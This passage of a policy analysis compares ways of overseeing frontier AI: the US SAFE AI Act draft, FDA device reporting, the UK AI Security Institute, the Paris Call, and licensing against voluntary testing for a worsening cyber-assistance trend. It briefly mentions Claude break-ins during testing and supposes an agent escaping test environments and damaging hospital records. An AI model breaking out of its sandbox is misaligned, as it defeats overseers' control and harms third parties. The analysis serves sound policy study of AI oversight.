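A White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire the external auditors. The short deadline favours auditors who already know a developer, and those auditors may also be the ones who depend most on that developer.

#### The SAFE AI Act

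The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Testing before internal use matters because the Claude break-ins happened during testing. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

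The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Enforcing such a bound requires measuring the same capability in successive rounds, and comparing results across rounds is difficult.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose an evaluator warns a company in March that its agent breaks out of test environments, and in June the agent damages a hospital's records. The warning would hurt the company's defense in court. This could make companies more careful about fixing the problems evaluators find, or more reluctant to commission tests that might reveal them. Rules that require the tests would remove the option of skipping them.

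Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if the draft became law in March 2027.

#### Prospects

Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

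### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its reporting rules are much older than today's AI and treat outside findings as a normal source of information.

Suppose a hospital finds that a stroke detector misses bleeds on one make of scanner. The rules work roughly as follows:

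1. The manufacturer has to consider information from any source, including a published study, once it becomes aware of it.
2. It reports to the FDA within 30 days if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It also reports a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again.
3. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.
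4. If the manufacturer corrects or recalls the device to reduce a risk to health, it generally tells the FDA within ten working days of starting.

Hospitals must also report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The FDA can order the manufacturers of some devices to carry out surveillance studies after release.

The malfunction rule is the most useful one for external evaluation because the hospital's study could lead to a report even if doctors caught every missed bleed in time. Under SB 53, a comparable flaw in a chatbot would usually not be reportable until someone was hurt.

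Event reports are a poor way to detect gradual decline, however. Suppose the software checks 1,000 stroke patients a year and its detection rate falls from 90% to 85%. Missed strokes rise from 100 to 150 a year, but each one looks like earlier misses, and a doctor who sees two of them has no reason to suspect a change. Detecting the decline requires comparing the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses across many patients.

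From 30 September to 1 December 2025, the FDA sought public comment on how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which data sources they rely on, what prompts a closer look, and how clinicians' use of a device changes over time. The request for information imposed no new duties on manufacturers. These are good questions for any provider's monitoring plan, because providers probably won't look more closely if they cannot say what would prompt them to.

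Fixing a device can also take longer than fixing a chatbot, since a significant change may need a new FDA review. A manufacturer can avoid some of that delay by getting the FDA to agree in advance to a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If an outside finding leads to a change within the plan, the manufacturer can release that change without a new submission.

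The regime covers only software that the FDA treats as a device, and US law exempts some tools that support clinicians' decisions. Epic's first sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA clearance, and no regulator required the university study that exposed its weaknesses.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release, and companies give it access voluntarily. The site that published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes AISI as a research organisation within a government department.

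A foreign government can also take that access away. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing American companies' most advanced models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October 2026, AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Such a gap can ruin a series of evaluation rounds, because evaluators may never get to test models that were released and withdrawn in the meantime.

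AISI gives its findings to the company, which can fix problems before release, and to the government. At the end of November AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about growing risks, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked them to publish the letter. AISI also publishes some test results. If a company releases a model despite a poor result, the government can warn the public or tell organisations to strengthen their defences, but it cannot use the finding to stop the release.

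The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, as the victims.

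Polo's last point is important for monitoring because a hospital that reports an attack can describe the damage, but only the AI's developer can search its logs for the same behaviour elsewhere. The government had not settled how far its rules should go or which risks to address, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration on AI safety, known as the Paris Call, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository.

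This idea is useful to anyone who compares rounds. If every entry came with a full finding record, a provider could check whether a competitor's problem was likely to affect its own model. The repository could also include models whose makers did not sign. For example, if the UK publishes AISI's results there, those results could include tests of Gemini.

The promise about outside testing is weaker. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A company could refuse a request for access and still claim to be keeping this promise. Signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards, backed by independent evaluation, but this covers only standards that national authorities have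 set or recognised, so companies have nothing to comply with in countries that lack them.

The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and commit themselves to information sharing and early warning. In the details, however, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not specify who must alert whom, about what, or how quickly. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties either.

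The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists.

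*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although the US treasury secretary took part in the talks. Most of the leading models come from the US or China, so the two governments best placed to enforce outside testing have made no commitment under it.

### How each approach would handle a worsening series

Suppose a company releases new versions of an assistant in January, May and September. Outsiders send each version the same 400 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the assistant helps with 12 (3%), then 20 (5%), then 36 (9%). Retests of the older versions confirm the rise.

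| Approach | Likely response to the series | Who could stop the September version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Three published summaries, which may not mention these tests | The company |
| Licensing | Approval in January, refusal in May or September | The regulator |
| Embedded evaluators | Warnings while each version is still in development | The regulator, if the evaluators work for it |
| Voluntary testing | Private reports to the company, some of them published later | The company |

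Disclosure requires few resources, and the government doesn't have to decide in advance which tests matter. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The weakness of disclosure is that customers, journalists and investors have to notice the trend and care about it. In the example, they might see three differently worded statements that the company considers its cyber risk acceptable. Disclosure would work much better if companies had to report the same external measure each time.

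Under licensing, a company that cannot sell its model loses sales until it fixes the problem, so it has a strong reason to act quickly. The effect depends heavily on the limit and on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the regulator's limit is a 6% success rate. The 95% intervals for the three rounds are about 1.7% to 5.2%, 3.3% to 7.6%, and 6.6% to 12.2%. If the company has to show that its rate is below the limit, the May version fails, because the true rate could be as high as 7.6%. If the regulator has to show that the rate is above the limit, only the September version fails. The first rule would therefore have led to action four months earlier.

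The main argument against licensing is limited regulatory capacity. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, licensing run by CAISI would constrain companies only as far as the agency's staff and tools allow. The institute counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released six major versions a year and an assessment took four weeks, that would be 120 weeks of work, or about three full-time teams. That workload is manageable, but releases tend to come close together, and a regulator with three teams and five models waiting would face pressure to hurry. Licensing can also miss a slow decline, because versions at 3%, 4% and 5% would all pass a 6% limit if the regulator considered only the measured rate.

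Supporters of private verifiers argue that government rules can't keep up with the technology. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But verifiers who compete for AI companies' business may do so by being lenient, an incentive auditors in other fields have also faced. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are so few companies. That seems right for a handful of very capable models, while private verifiers are more plausible for the thousands of products built on them.

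Embedded evaluators could catch the trend earliest, because they can test a version before the company finishes it. They would also see internal use, which a release gate can miss. In a legislative outline published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" and giving the government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Critics in the article replied that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

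When evaluators are embedded in companies, the public may learn little of what they find, and evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may start to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators and giving them a right to publish would help. Few people would be needed, since the total would be 30 if each of five companies had as many evaluators as METR has at Anthropic. Whom the evaluators work for matters more than how many there are. An evaluator invited by the company can warn it about the September version, but under the SAFE draft the government could block the release in response to such a warning.

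Voluntary testing is the quickest to set up, and companies may speak more openly to a tester who cannot fine them. AISI got access to unreleased models without waiting for a law. But in the example, AISI could only report its results of 3%, 5% and 9% and hope the company acted, and the company could refuse the fourth round. A company with worsening results has the most reason to refuse. Governments that rely on voluntary testing could reduce this problem by publishing when they asked for access and whether they got it.
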